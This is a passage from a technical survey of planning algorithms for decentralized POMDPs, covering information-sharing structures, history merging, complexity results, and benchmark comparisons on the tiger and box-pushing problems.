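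All this requires arrivals at the two devices to be independent. If bursts of traffic tend to reach both devices, device 1's recent arrivals help predict whether device 2 holds a packet, and forgetting them may lower the reward.

A broadcast structure replaces the shared actions with a component of the state that every agent sees, such as the weather for a team of delivery robots. Each robot's position depends on the weather, its previous position and its own moves. Given the weather record, one robot's past positions don't help predict another's, so a robot again needs only its current position and the common information. Past weather still matters because it helps predict how far the other robots have come.

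The argument fails if two agents can both change the component that everyone sees. Suppose that component is a box that two robots can push. If the box moves although robot 1 did not push it, robot 1 can conclude that robot 2 did. Robot 1 can then no longer forget its own past actions, because they carry information about robot 2.

When the argument holds, an agent has at most as many relevant private values as local states. If the number of agents is also fixed and the horizon is smaller than the number of states, planning is in PSPACE.

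### One agent knows everything the other knows

In a nested information structure, the agents are ranked so that each knows everything the agents below it know. With two agents, agent 2 knows agent 1's whole history. That history is therefore common information, so agent 1 knows exactly as much as the coordinator, and only agent 2 needs a prescription that depends on private information.

Suppose agent 2 in the tiger problem hears agent 1's sounds as well as its own, while agent 1 hears only its own. Both listen twice. If agent 1's two sounds came from the same side, both agents open the other door, even if agent 2's sounds both came from the opposite side. In that case agent 2 considers the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, but opening the same door as agent 1 earns −15 on average, while letting agent 1 open it alone earns −46. If agent 1's two sounds came from different sides,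 agent 1 listens, and agent 2 opens a door alone if its two sounds came from the same side. The total expected reward is 10.27, compared with 8.82 when both agents share their sounds one step late and 13.02 when both share them immediately.

Nesting also makes the last decision easier to compute. The coordinator can fix an action for agent 1 and then find agent 2's best response to each of its four private values separately. At the third step, this means computing $3\times4\times3=36$ action values for each common record instead of comparing 243 joint prescriptions. At earlier steps, the shortcut works only if the coordinator's next belief does not depend on agent 2's prescription. Agent 2's private information also keeps growing unless its observations eventually reach agent 1.

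### Independent transitions and observations

Goldman and Zilberstein identified a class of problems in which agents share nothing and still need very little private information. The state again splits into one local state per agent. Each agent's actions affect only its own local state, its observations depend only on its own actions and local state, and the agents' observations together determine the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each agent's own observations then determine its local state, because the other agents learn nothing about it.

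They also proved that an agent needs to remember only its current local state, provided its partner's policy also uses only the current local state. Dibangoye and colleagues removed that condition by induction from the last step. Neither agent affects the other or observes anything about it, so agent 2's histories have the same probabilities whatever agent 1 has seen. Agent 1's best last action therefore depends only on its current local state, whatever policy agent 2 follows. The value of the last step then depends on agent 1's past only through that state, so the same reasoning applies one step earlier.

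A policy is then a table with one entry for each local state and step. For a robot with five possible moves on an 8 × 8 grid with horizon 10, the table has 640 entries, while there are nearly two million possible paths up to the tenth step. Given a table for each robot, a computer can check the expected reward in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP rather than NEXP. It is still NP-hard, and each robot has about $10^{447}$ possible tables.

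Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem is in P if the two robots have one fixed meeting point and every move costs the same, because each robot can then minimize its own expected travel cost. The same holds for several possible meeting points if neither robot would ever gain by changing its destination on the way.

Everyday details can break the independence. Two robots may be able to push the same obstacle, or one robot's flashlight may change what the other can see. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, show that the worst case is then as hard as the general problem:

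- If the transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, the problem splits into one easy problem per agent.
- If only the rewards are independent, it is NEXP-complete.
- It is also NEXP-complete if the rewards are independent and the agents interact only through certain events, for instance when one agent cannot finish a task until the other has prepared it.

The last result requires the number of such interactions to grow in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only logarithmically, the problem is again in NP. The case where the agents' observations together do not reveal the state is also open. Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured that an agent then needs its entire history, even with independent transitions and observations.

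### Merging private histories

A planner can also look for redundant private information in a problem that has none of these special structures. Oliehoek, Spaan and their co-authors give a test in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014). An agent's private histories $\vec o_i$ and $\vec o_i'$ are probabilistically equivalent if

$$\Pr(s,\vec o_{-i}\mid\vec o_i)=\Pr(s,\vec o_{-i}\mid\vec o_i')$$

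for every state $s$ and every combination $\vec o_{-i}$ of the other agents' histories. Both histories then give agent $i$ the same multi-agent belief and therefore the same best response, so the planner can assign both the same action without losing reward.

In the tiger problem, suppose that both agents have listened twice. If agent 1 heard the tiger on the left and then on the right, it has the same probabilities for the tiger's position and for agent 2's sounds as if it had heard the reverse. The planner can merge these two histories, which leaves three per agent instead of four and 729 joint prescriptions instead of 6,561. After ten rounds of listening, only the number of left sounds matters:

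| Sharing in the tiger problem | Private histories per agent after ten sounds | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps late | 4 | 3 |
| Every four steps | at most 8 | at most 4 |
| Actions only, or nothing | 1,024 | 11 |
| Agent 2 also hears agent 1's sounds | 1 for agent 1, 1,024 for agent 2 | 1 for agent 1, 11 for agent 2 |

With 11 histories per agent, the coordinator has about $3\times10^{10}$ joint prescriptions to compare at that step. Without merging or sharing, it has about $10^{977}$.

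Whether two histories are equivalent depends on the policies the agents have followed so far. Suppose agent 2's policy is to listen first and then open a door if it heard the tiger on the right. If agent 1 heard left and then right, the probability that agent 2 opened a door is 0.5. If agent 1 heard right and then left, the probability is 0.745, because agent 2 probably also heard the tiger on the right at first. Because these probabilities differ, the planner can't merge the two histories.

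Two histories that pass the test stay equivalent when the same observations follow both, whatever the other agents do next. The planner can therefore extend each merged group by one sound, test the results and merge again, without ever listing all 1,024 histories. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) proves the corresponding property for its own clusters of histories, so they can also be built one step at a time.

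The test is strict because it allows for every way an agent's partner might use its own history. Suppose each agent also sees a lamp, and the two lamps usually show the same color but have no connection to the tiger. If agent 1 sees red, its partner probably sees red too, so the test does not merge histories that differ only in color, even though both agents could ignore their lamps without doing any worse.

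Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis handle this case with a definition that covers all the agents at once. Each agent keeps a summary of its private information, and Tavafoghi and colleagues call these summaries sufficient private information if they meet four conditions:

1. An agent can update its summary from the previous summary and its new data.
2. Given the common information and the joint action, the agents' summaries predict the next summaries and the next shared data as well as their full private information would.
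3. An agent's summary and the common information predict its expected reward as well as its full private information would, if all agents act on their summaries.
4. An agent's summary and the common information predict the other agents' summaries as well as its full private information would.

Leaving out both lamps meets all four conditions, because agent 1 no longer has to predict a color that agent 2 ignores. The fourth condition prevents the agents from discarding too much, such as a lamp color that reveals what the partner has heard.

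The team loses nothing if each agent acts only on its summary and on a common belief about the state and everyone's summaries. In one example, an encoder observes a random source and sends symbols to a decoder, which reconstructs the source's values. If each source value depends on the previous $k$ and the decoder may take $\delta$ extra steps, the encoder needs only the last $\max(k,\delta+1)$ values, and the decoder needs no private information. For a binary source with $k=1$ and $\delta=2$, the encoder's private information has eight possibilities, compared with 1,048,576 for the full record after 20 steps.

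Tavafoghi and colleagues leave open how to find the shortest summary that meets the four conditions. An agent's full private information always meets them, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee a shorter summary.

### Beliefs that do not depend on past strategies

When private information can take only a few values, each prescription is short, but the coordinator may still need a separate belief for every sequence of past prescriptions. It can avoid this if the common-information belief is strategy-independent, meaning that any two past joint policies that can produce the same common information give the same probabilities for the state and the private information.

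Sharing information with a one-step delay satisfies this condition, but a two-step delay generally violates it, because an agent's latest action is still private and depends on its policy. Control sharing can also violate it, because what an action reveals about an agent's observations depends on that agent's policy.

The condition reduces the number of situations the coordinator must consider. In the earlier example with two steps and a common observation at each, strategy-independent beliefs would cut the situations at the second step from 64 to four, and the pairs of prescriptions the coordinator compares there from 16,384 to 1,024.

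Liu and Zhang build their planning algorithm on this condition, and they also require informative observations. For some $\gamma>0$, any two distributions $b$ and $b'$ over the states must satisfy

$$\big\|O^\top b-O^\top b'\big\|_1\ \geq\ \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1,$$

where $O^\top b$ is the distribution of the joint observation when the state has distribution $b$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. When both agents listen in the tiger problem, $\gamma$ is 0.7. With useless sensors it is 0. Only the agents' joint observation has to be informative, and a single agent may see nothing useful.

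Neither sharing nor informative observations is enough alone. Liu and Zhang prove that if either is missing, finding even an approximate person-by-person optimum is PSPACE-hard. If observations can be useless, a team that shares everything still faces an arbitrary POMDP. If the agents share nothing, the problem can be hard even when the joint observation reveals the state. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding to a POMDP a second agent that sees the state but cannot affect it, which doesn't help the agent whose actions matter.

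### Planning in quasi-polynomial time

When both conditions hold, the coordinator can forget old common information. Four sounds from the left raise a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left to 0.9990, and a belief of 0.85 to 0.9998, so a coordinator that had forgotten one older sound would end up with almost the same belief as one that remembered it. Liu and Zhang let the coordinator keep only the most recent common data and run backward induction on these short records.

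Their error bound shows how precise the short records must be. If, averaged over the records that occur, they predict each step's expected reward to within $\epsilon_r$ and the probabilities of the next shared data to within $\epsilon_z$, and each one-step problem is solved to within $\epsilon_e$, the resulting joint policy is an equilibrium to within

$$2h\,\epsilon_r+h^2\epsilon_z+h\,\epsilon_e.$$

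For horizon 10 and errors of 0.001 each, this is 0.13, where the total reward can be as high as 10. Errors in predicting the shared data matter most because they carry over into later steps. Averaging is important because some rare records would require a very long memory for an accurate belief, but they hardly affect the team's expected reward.

The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like $N^{\log N}$ with the size $N$ of the problem. For $N=1{,}000$ and logarithms to base 2, that is about $10^{30}$, against $10^{301}$ for $2^N$. This describes growth and does not mean that small problems are cheap. For the version that learns an unknown model by trial, the bound is

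$$(AO)^{\,C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}},$$

where $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, $H$ is the horizon, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the exponent by more than 16. Even if $C$ were 1, a problem as small as the tiger problem, with $\gamma=0.7$, $H=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, would give a bound of about $10^{46}$.

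For a team, an equilibrium is only a person-by-person optimum. In the tiger problem with sharing one step late, the policy "both always open the left door" is an equilibrium, although it earns −45 over three steps and the team optimum earns 8.82. The shared sounds don't help an agent do better by changing its policy alone, because its partner resets the tiger by opening a door at every step. An algorithm that returned this policy would satisfy the equilibrium guarantee.

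To find an approximate team optimum, the algorithm has to choose the best joint prescription at every step, which is NP-hard in general. Liu and Zhang give three conditions that make the choice easy:

- **Turns.** At each step only one agent affects the state, and the team's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action. Each agent's best prescription can then be found separately.
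- **Nesting.** Each agent's private information determines that of the agents below it, so the planner can choose one agent's actions after another's, as in the tiger example with one-way sharing.
- **Separate subsystems.** States, transitions, observations, beliefs and rewards all split into one part per agent.

What a team optimum requires depends on the sharing rule:

| Sharing rule | Private information | What finding a team optimum also requires |
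|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | none | nothing |
| Agent 1's observations at once, agent 2's one step late | agent 2's latest observation | nothing, because this is nested |
| Agent 1 alone controls the state, and agent 2's observations arrive $d$ steps late | agent 2's last $d$ observations | a reward that is a sum over agents |
| No agent affects the state, and all observations arrive $d$ steps late | each agent's last $d$ observations | a reward that is a sum over agents |
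| Everything one step late | each agent's latest observation | separate subsystems |

A reward that is a sum over agents can't favor agents taking the same action. The tiger problem doesn't fit this form, because the team loses 50 if both agents open the tiger's door together and 101 if one opens it alone. So when agents share data with a one-step delay and need to coordinate their actions, the quasi-polynomial guarantee covers only an equilibrium.

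### The objection about signalling

Strategy-independent beliefs seem to exclude signalling, the most characteristic behavior of a team. In the light problem, for example, the common-information belief depends on agent 1's switching policy. A planner that relies on strategy independence can't handle that problem or Witsenhausen's counterexample.

In the problems this assumption covers, agents have nothing to signal, because any agent that could read a signal already knows the information behind it. An information structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action influences another agent, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it acted. It is strictly quasi-classical if the second agent also knows the action. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, a strictly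 quasi-classical structure has strategy-independent beliefs. Conversely, if the agents have perfect recall, strategy-independent beliefs imply a strictly quasi-classical structure, apart from events of probability zero.

The assumption that beliefs do not depend on past policies can also be relaxed for some teams. In a quasi-classical structure, an agent that knows its partner's policy and data can work out its partner's action. Liu and colleagues add such actions to the common information, which makes the beliefs strategy-independent without changing the best achievable reward. They then solve the new problem and translate the solution back to the original one.

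The reply does not help teams that have no other way to pass on their data. If agent 2 can learn agent 1's bit only from the light, the structure is not quasi-classical. Liu and colleagues prove that problems outside the quasi-classical class are PSPACE-hard even if the joint observations are informative and several further conditions hold. We therefore can't expect a fast algorithm for all of them, but the result leaves open whether restrictions other than strategy independence would also work.

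### Choosing what to share

So far the rules for sharing have been fixed. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the agents share some data automatically and can share more for a penalty. At each step, they first decide which private data to send and then choose their actions. A planner can treat this as a Dec-POMDP with twice as many steps. The worst case is still hard, because if the penalty is too high, the agents won't send any extra data and the original problem remains.

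If an agent may use its private information to decide what to send, sending nothing also conveys information, and Liu and colleagues prove that planning is then NP-hard even for quasi-classical problems. They therefore require agents to choose which items to send using only common information, although the items themselves may be private. With this and two further restrictions, the agents can find an approximate optimum in quasi-polynomial time for several sharing rules, provided that the one-step team problems that arise during planning are easy to solve.

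The restriction can lower the team's reward. In the two-bit problem, suppose sending a message reduces the reward by 0.2. If agent 1 must decide whether to send without using its bit $x$, its best choice is to always send the bit, and the team earns 0.8. If the decision can depend on $x$, agent 1 sends a message only when $x=1$, so silence means $x=0$, and the team earns 0.9 on average.

Liu and colleagues tested a learning algorithm on the tiger problem with rewards rescaled between 0 and 1. The agents shared their data one step late and could share more in exchange for a penalty. At horizon 10, they earned 3.31 without extra sharing, 3.69 after subtracting a penalty of 0.01 per shared item, and 3.87 when all sharing was penalty-free. In a second problem, on a 3 × 3 grid, they earned only 0.15 at horizon 10 with penalty-free full sharing, compared with 0.73 without extra sharing. Agents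 can always ignore data, so full sharing can't lower the optimum, and the algorithm must have failed to find good policies in that case.

In another 2026 model, from *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, the time until an agent can next share its data is random and can depend on the state and on the agents' actions. For example, a rescue aircraft might regain contact by leaving an area where an enemy is jamming its signals. Agents pool their observations and actions while they are in contact, and their private information grows while they are not. Planning therefore includes deciding when to move to a place where communication works.

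This model contains the plain Dec-POMDP, immediate sharing, delayed sharing and costly messages as special cases. It is also NEXP-complete, because agents may never be in contact. In a simulated medical evacuation with horizon 7, the best plan with occasional contact earned a reward of 6.36, compared with 6.62 with full sharing and 3.27 with none. But in a firefighting benchmark with horizon 3, even full sharing raised the best expected reward only from −5.74 to −5.72.

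## Algorithms that avoid listing every prescription

When the agents' private information keeps growing, the coordinator soon has too many joint prescriptions to compare. In the tiger problem, if the agents share nothing, there are 43 million joint prescriptions at the fourth step and about $1.9\times10^{15}$ at the fifth. Yet several programs find good joint policies for this problem at horizon 100. They rule out many prescriptions at once, choose for one agent at a time, or limit what the agents remember. Most of them give up a guarantee on the quality of the policy they find.

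### Searching partial joint policies

A partial joint policy specifies what every agent does during only the first few steps. Multi-agent A\* starts from the empty policy and repeatedly extends the most promising partial policy by one step. It ranks partial policies by an upper bound on the reward of any completion. This bound is the expected reward of the steps already specified plus an optimistic estimate, called a heuristic, for the remaining steps. The search stops when the policy with the highest bound is complete, because no other policy can do better. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced the method in 2005, in a paper they later posted online as *MAA\** (2012). It was the first heuristic search that always finds a team optimum.

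In the tiger problem with horizon 3, the heuristic can assume that the agents share every sound immediately from some point on. If both agents listen at the first step, the bound is 13.02. If both open the same door, it is −15 + 10.82, or about −4.19, and the other joint actions have even lower bounds. The search therefore extends "both listen" and computes a bound for each of the 81 joint decision rules at the second step. The rule that both agents listen again, whatever they heard, has a bound of 13.02, and the best of the other 80 has a bound of 0.76. The search then evaluates the 6,561 joint decision rules for the third step, and the best of them gives a total of 5.19. No other partial policy has a bound that high, so this is the team optimum. The search computes 6,651 values in all, compared with 4,782,969 joint policies.

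With a looser heuristic, the search discards less. If the estimate assumes that the agents can see the tiger, every remaining step is worth 20. The bound for both agents opening the left door at the first step is then 25, and the search can't rule out that choice until it has extended it.

At longer horizons, a partial policy has too many extensions to list. A single partial policy for four steps has $1.9\times10^{15}$. The algorithm in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* merges equivalent histories and generates the extensions one at a time, best first. In 2023 Koops, Jansen, Junges and Simão introduced a small-step search, which fixes the action for one history of one agent at a time. In the tiger problem, each partial policy then has only three extensions, whatever the horizon. The search tree is deeper, with 62 levels at horizon 5 instead of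 five, but rejecting one bad action eliminates every decision rule that contains it. The algorithm computes its heuristic by calling itself on a relaxed problem in which the agents pool their observations only once. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* extends this search to agents that are sometimes in contact, fixing the actions for their pooled histories before those for their private ones.

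Exact search still runs out of time or memory at short horizons. In the box-pushing benchmark, two robots can each push a small box or push a large one together. The 2023 algorithm gets no further than horizon 10 on this benchmark and horizon 6 on a small grid problem.

Koops, Junges and Jansen give up exactness in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**. Their agents remember only their last few observations, usually two or three. If each agent remembers three, an agent in the tiger problem needs 783 table entries for horizon 100, instead of about $10^{30}$. That still leaves about $10^{747}$ joint policies, so the algorithm also caps the number of partial policies it extends and uses a heuristic that looks only a few steps ahead. For box pushing at horizon 100, it found a joint policy with a value of 2,433.5.

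A second program by Koops and colleagues computes an upper bound on the value of any joint policy. It reveals the state to the agents every few steps, which can only raise the optimum, and this splits the horizon into short blocks. For box pushing at horizon 100, the bound is 2,453.4, so the policy they found is within 1 percent of the team optimum. For the tiger problem, the best policy they found earns 170.9 and the bound is 206.4, so a considerably better policy could exist.

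### Choosing a joint decision rule by integer programming

Methods that plan with occupancy states repeatedly solve the smaller problem of finding the best joint decision rule for one occupancy state, given an estimate of all later rewards. Dibangoye and colleagues wrote this problem as an integer program, which describes the rules with a small set of yes-or-no variables instead of listing them all.

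Let $x_i(a_i\mid\vec o_i)$ be 1 if agent $i$'s rule assigns action $a_i$ to history $\vec o_i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $w(\vec o,a)$ be the reward, now and later, from joint action $a$ at joint history $\vec o$, weighted by the probability of $\vec o$. The program is

$$\max_{x,y}\ \sum_{\vec o,a}w(\vec o,a)\,y(\vec o,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y(\vec o,a)\le x_i(a_i\mid\vec o_i),\ \ \sum_a y(\vec o,a)=1,\ \ \sum_{a_i}x_i(a_i\mid\vec o_i)=1.$$

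The variable $y(\vec o,a)$ records whether the team takes joint action $a$ at $\vec o$. The inequality allows this only if every agent's own rule selects that agent's part of $a$. At the third step of the tiger problem, 24 yes-or-no variables can represent any of the 6,561 joint decision rules.

A solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve but gives only an upper bound. In the two-bit problem, two joint answers win for each pair of bits. If every $x$ is 1/2, the constraints allow each winning joint answer a $y$ of 1/2, so the program's value is 1, which no joint policy can achieve. The solver then branches by fixing one variable, such as agent 1's answer when its bit is 0. Whether that answer is fixed as 0 or 1, the upper bound drops to 3/4. Always giving the same answer achieves 3/4, so the solver can stop without comparing the 16 joint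 policies.

Larger problems may need exponentially many branches. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) note in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* that choosing the best joint decision rule is NP-hard even when the estimate of later rewards is a single linear function of the occupancy state. The card problem that encodes maximum cut is an example. Their method applies to nested information structures, such as a platoon of automated vehicles in which each vehicle passes its data to the one behind it. There, as in the earlier tiger example with one-way sharing, the planner can choose one agent's action for one history at a time.

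### Point-based planning for the coordinator

Point-based methods rely on the value function being convex. They store a set of linear functions, each giving the value of one plan, and improve the set only at selected beliefs. A single agent can do this by trying every action at each selected belief, but the coordinator would have to try every joint prescription.

Tang and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step of the coordinator's problem into stages. The coordinator chooses agent 1's prescription, then agent 2's, and only then does the state change. Let $\alpha$ be one of the linear functions stored for the stage after agent 1's choice. The best prescription for agent 1 under $\alpha$ is

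$$\gamma_1(p_1)=\arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{s,p_2}b(s,p_1,p_2)\,\alpha(s,p_1,p_2,a_1).$$

Because $\alpha$ fixes everything that happens afterward, including agent 2's prescription, the coordinator can choose agent 1's best action separately for each private value $p_1$. In a version of the tiger problem with seven private values, this means computing 21 action values for each linear function instead of comparing agent 1's 2,187 prescriptions.

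These improvements raise a lower bound on the optimal value. Proving that a joint policy is nearly optimal also requires an upper bound, and the shortcut doesn't work for that. Updating the upper bound means choosing a prescription together with a linear function, which can be any solution of a system of inequalities rather than one from a short list. This is a bilinear program, and such programs are NP-hard in general. Tang and colleagues used a commercial solver for them.

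They ran the method on tiger problems that never end, with sharing one step late and later rewards discounted:

| Doors | Discount factor | Joint prescriptions | Value of the policy found | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.8 × 10⁶ | 32.770 | 32.779 | 56 seconds |
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.8 × 10⁶ | 388.40 | 388.41 | 35 minutes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.714 | 6.724 | 18 hours |
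| 3 | 0.99 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 76.3 | 222.3 | stopped after 24 hours |

In the third row, the program had a policy worth 5.99 after three hours and spent much of the remaining time lowering the upper bound. Finding a good policy was much easier than proving that no better one exists. In all four problems, the number of private values stays fixed, unlike in the plain Dec-POMDP.

### One agent's decision rule at a time

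Peralez and colleagues apply the same idea to teams whose members share no information, an approach they call sequential central planning. They prove that the planner can choose one agent's decision rule at a time without losing optimality.

1. The maximum over joint decision rules equals the maximum over agent 1's rules of the maximum over agent 2's rules, and so on, in any order of the agents:
$$\max_{\delta}Q(\xi,\delta)=\max_{\delta_1}\cdots\max_{\delta_n}Q(\xi,(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)),$$
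where $Q(\xi,\delta)$ is the best total reward after the planner chooses $\delta$ in occupancy state $\xi$.
2. The planner can therefore replace each step by $n$ planning steps, one per agent. Between them, the hidden state stays the same except that it also records the actions already chosen. The reward and the new observations come after the last agent's choice. A horizon of $h$ becomes $nh$.
3. Every joint policy in the new problem corresponds to one in the old problem with the same value. The planner chooses agent 2's rule after agent 1's, but the rule still maps only agent 2's own history to an action. Agent 2 learns nothing about agent 1's action, and at execution the agents still act simultaneously.
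4. The occupancy state extended by the recorded actions is all that the planner needs to remember. The optimal value is piecewise linear and convex in it, as before.

The planner can then choose each rule using Tang and colleagues' formula, with histories in place of private values. For each stored linear function, it picks the best action for each of the agent's histories separately, without an integer program. *An $\epsilon$-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) extends this approach to games between two opponents.

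To test the idea, Peralez and colleagues ran two versions of the learning algorithm oSARSA. One chooses a single agent's rule at a time, and the other chooses all agents' rules together with an integer program. The algorithm keeps just one linear function per planning step, so each choice is a best response to the current plan for later steps. Such a method can get stuck in the same way as improving one agent's policy at a time. The algorithm therefore sometimes takes rules from a random or other simple policy, and sometimes accepts a worse plan, though less often as the run goes on. Each run had one hour on one processor core, and the reported results are the best of three runs.

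On the tiger problem at horizon 100, the sequential version earned 170.91 and the simultaneous version 169.30. On box pushing, the sequential version earned 2,366.21 and the simultaneous version 1,895.16. On two other benchmarks at horizon 100, a 3 × 3 grid and a pair of Mars rovers, the simultaneous version did not finish within the hour. The difference grew with the number of agents. In a tiger problem with five agents, the simultaneous version finished only at horizon 2, while the sequential version produced policies up to horizon 10.

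These policies can be far from optimal, however. With five agents, the sequential version earned 3.84 at horizon 4 but −5.43 at horizon 8. The agents could have earned at least 7.68 by following the four-step plan twice. If the tiger is more likely to be on one side after the first four steps, either the plan or its mirror image still earns at least 3.84 over the next four. The algorithm approaches the optimum only as running time grows without limit, and it gives no upper bound to show how far its current policy is from optimal.

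### Whether simultaneous choice is the main obstacle

Peralez and colleagues argue that the main problem with earlier methods is choosing all agents' rules simultaneously, rather than the doubly exponential growth in the number of joint policies. Their experiments support part of this claim. Both versions search the same joint policies with the same algorithm, and the one that needs less computation per choice performs better. The earlier comparison with a single planner also showed that a large number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard.

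Even when the planner chooses rules one at a time, each agent's best rule still depends on the other's. Each stored linear function fixes agent 2's rule, and agent 1 only responds to it. To be certain of finding the best joint rule, the planner may need a linear function for every rule agent 2 might follow. At the third step of the tiger problem, agent 2 has 81 rules, and finding agent 1's best response to each requires computing 12 action values. The total is 972, fewer than the 6,561 joint rules. At the fifth step, the planner would compute about two billion action values, compared with $1.9\times10^{15}$ joint rules. The work is roughly the square root of the number of joint rules, which is still doubly exponential in the horizon.

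The card problem leads to the same conclusion. It has only one decision, and its occupancy state has four entries for each line of the network. If a polynomial number of linear functions were always enough, and the planner could find them quickly, the sequential method would solve maximum cut in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, this must fail for some networks. The obstacle is that the agents' best answers depend on each other, not a long horizon or the order in which the planner chooses, since private histories do not grow with time.

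The abstract of the paper describes the cost of choosing a rule as falling from doubly exponential to polynomial. The precise statement is that the cost is polynomial in the number of entries in the occupancy state and in the number of stored linear functions. With $|A|$ actions per agent and $|\Omega|$ joint observations, their bound for planning step $\tau$ is proportional to

$$|V|\,|S|^2\,\big(|A|\,|\Omega|\big)^{\tau},$$

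where $|V|$ is the number of linear functions. The bound is exponential in $\tau$, and the proof limits $|V|$ only by the number of joint policies. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-hard.

In the tiger problem, a full occupancy state at the hundredth step would have about $8\times10^{59}$ entries, more than any computer can store, so a program that reaches horizon 100 has to merge histories or forget observations. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) identifies the number of joint histories as a major bottleneck even when actions have deterministic effects, because agents that don't know the initial state may still see many different observation sequences. For problems with thousands of observations per agent, the paper therefore uses a faster version of Nair and colleagues' method, which improves one agent's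 policy at a time.

### Learned prescriptions

A neural network can represent a prescription without listing its entries. The network maps the common information and one possible value of the private information to an action, so the agents compute an entry only when they need it.

In 2019 Jakob Foerster and colleagues used this idea in the Bayesian action decoder, a program for the card game Hanabi. Hanabi players cooperate to play cards in order, and each player sees the other players' cards but not their own. Everyone sees every action, so the actions are common information. When a player acts, the program lowers the probability of the hands for which the prescription would have led to a different action. A partner can then learn more from a hint than its literal content, which is a form of signalling. There are nearly ten million possible five-card hands, too many for the program to track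 an exact belief, so it approximates the belief with separate probabilities for each card. With two players it scored about 24 out of 25 on average, higher than any earlier published program.

In 2020, Adam Lerer and colleagues added search during play and raised the average two-player Hanabi score to 24.61. Samuel Sokota and colleagues (2021) instead focused on finding optimal joint policies more reliably in small games. Their method, approximate policy iteration, uses a network to propose a limited number of likely prescriptions, evaluates them, and trains the network to prefer the best one. It succeeded in small games where other learning methods did not, but it was too slow for Hanabi. Tang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and found that experiments with the coordinator approach had either used this kind of learning or been limited to problems with very little private information.

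In larger engineering problems, researchers usually train each agent's policy directly, without a coordinator. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much performance such teams lose. In their largest test systems, each of four agents inspects and repairs one component that wears out over time, and the system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components do. These systems are small enough that a standard POMDP solver can compute a nearly optimal policy for a single planner who receives all the observations, and the value of that policy serves as the reference.

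When all four components had to work, the decentralized methods lost only 0.3 percent on average. When one working component was enough, they lost 10.3 percent on average, and the best method lost 6.3 percent. This makes sense because each agent can look after its own component when every component is necessary, but when one is enough, some but not all of the agents should pay for repairs.

These percentages combine two kinds of loss. A team with private information may be unable to match the single planner even with its best joint policy, and the learning methods may also fail to find that policy. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because nobody computed the team optimum.

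### Agents with bounded memory

A different way to avoid the growth of private histories is to give each agent a fixed number of memory states. At every step the agent uses its current observation and memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan use such agents in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026). Their algorithm improves one agent's rule for one step at a time, holding everything else fixed. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory.

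Methods of this kind often stop at a poor joint policy. Mixing the old rule with the improved one, instead of replacing it, makes this less likely because the agents keep trying different actions. Giving extra weight to high rewards during the early rounds also helps. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose between actions $a$ and $b$. The team earns 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 otherwise. If agent 2 chooses $a$ with probability 0.9, agent 1 expects 0.8 from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$, so ordinary improvement leads both agents to choose $a$, and the team earns 2.

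The algorithm instead ranks each action by

$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\lambda$ gives high rewards more weight. With $\lambda=1$, action $a$ scores 1.9 and $b$ scores 3.7. Agent 1 switches to $b$, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The algorithm then lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so that the final rounds maximize the ordinary expected reward. On box pushing at horizon 100 with two memory states, the full algorithm earned 2,352.18. Without one or both of the changes, it earned at most 771.35.

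It guarantees only that, when it stops, no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step. An agent might still gain by changing its rules at several steps. In the tiger problem, always listening and recording nothing in memory meets this guarantee. Opening a door after only one sound loses reward, and storing a sound is useless unless the agent later acts on it. An agent that changed both could do better, as the earlier example at horizon 3 showed. Two of the three reduced versions of the algorithm earned −200 at horizon 100, the same as always listening.

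### Horizon 100 and the worst case

Several of these methods have results for the same two benchmarks at horizon 100:

| Method | Tiger | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the team optimum (Koops and colleagues) | 206.4 | 2,453.4 |
| Search with a short window of observations (Koops and colleagues) | 170.9 | 2,433.5 |
| One agent's rule at a time (Peralez and colleagues) | 170.91 | 2,366.21 |
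| All agents' rules at once (Peralez and colleagues) | 169.30 | 1,895.16 |
| Four memory states (Sinha and colleagues) | 152.04 | 2,421.33 |
| Current observation only (Sinha and colleagues) | −123.01 | 2,228.57 |

The experiments used different computers and time limits, so small differences between their results mean little. The sequential method did best on the tiger problem, but the window search and the four-state agents both did better than it on box pushing.

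Even a horizon of 100 does not make these particular problems hard. In the tiger problem, if the agents repeat the optimal three-step team plan 33 times and listen once at the end, they earn $33\times5.1908-2=169.30$. That matches the simultaneous version's result and is within 1 percent of the best known value. Each agent only has to remember its place in the cycle and one sound.

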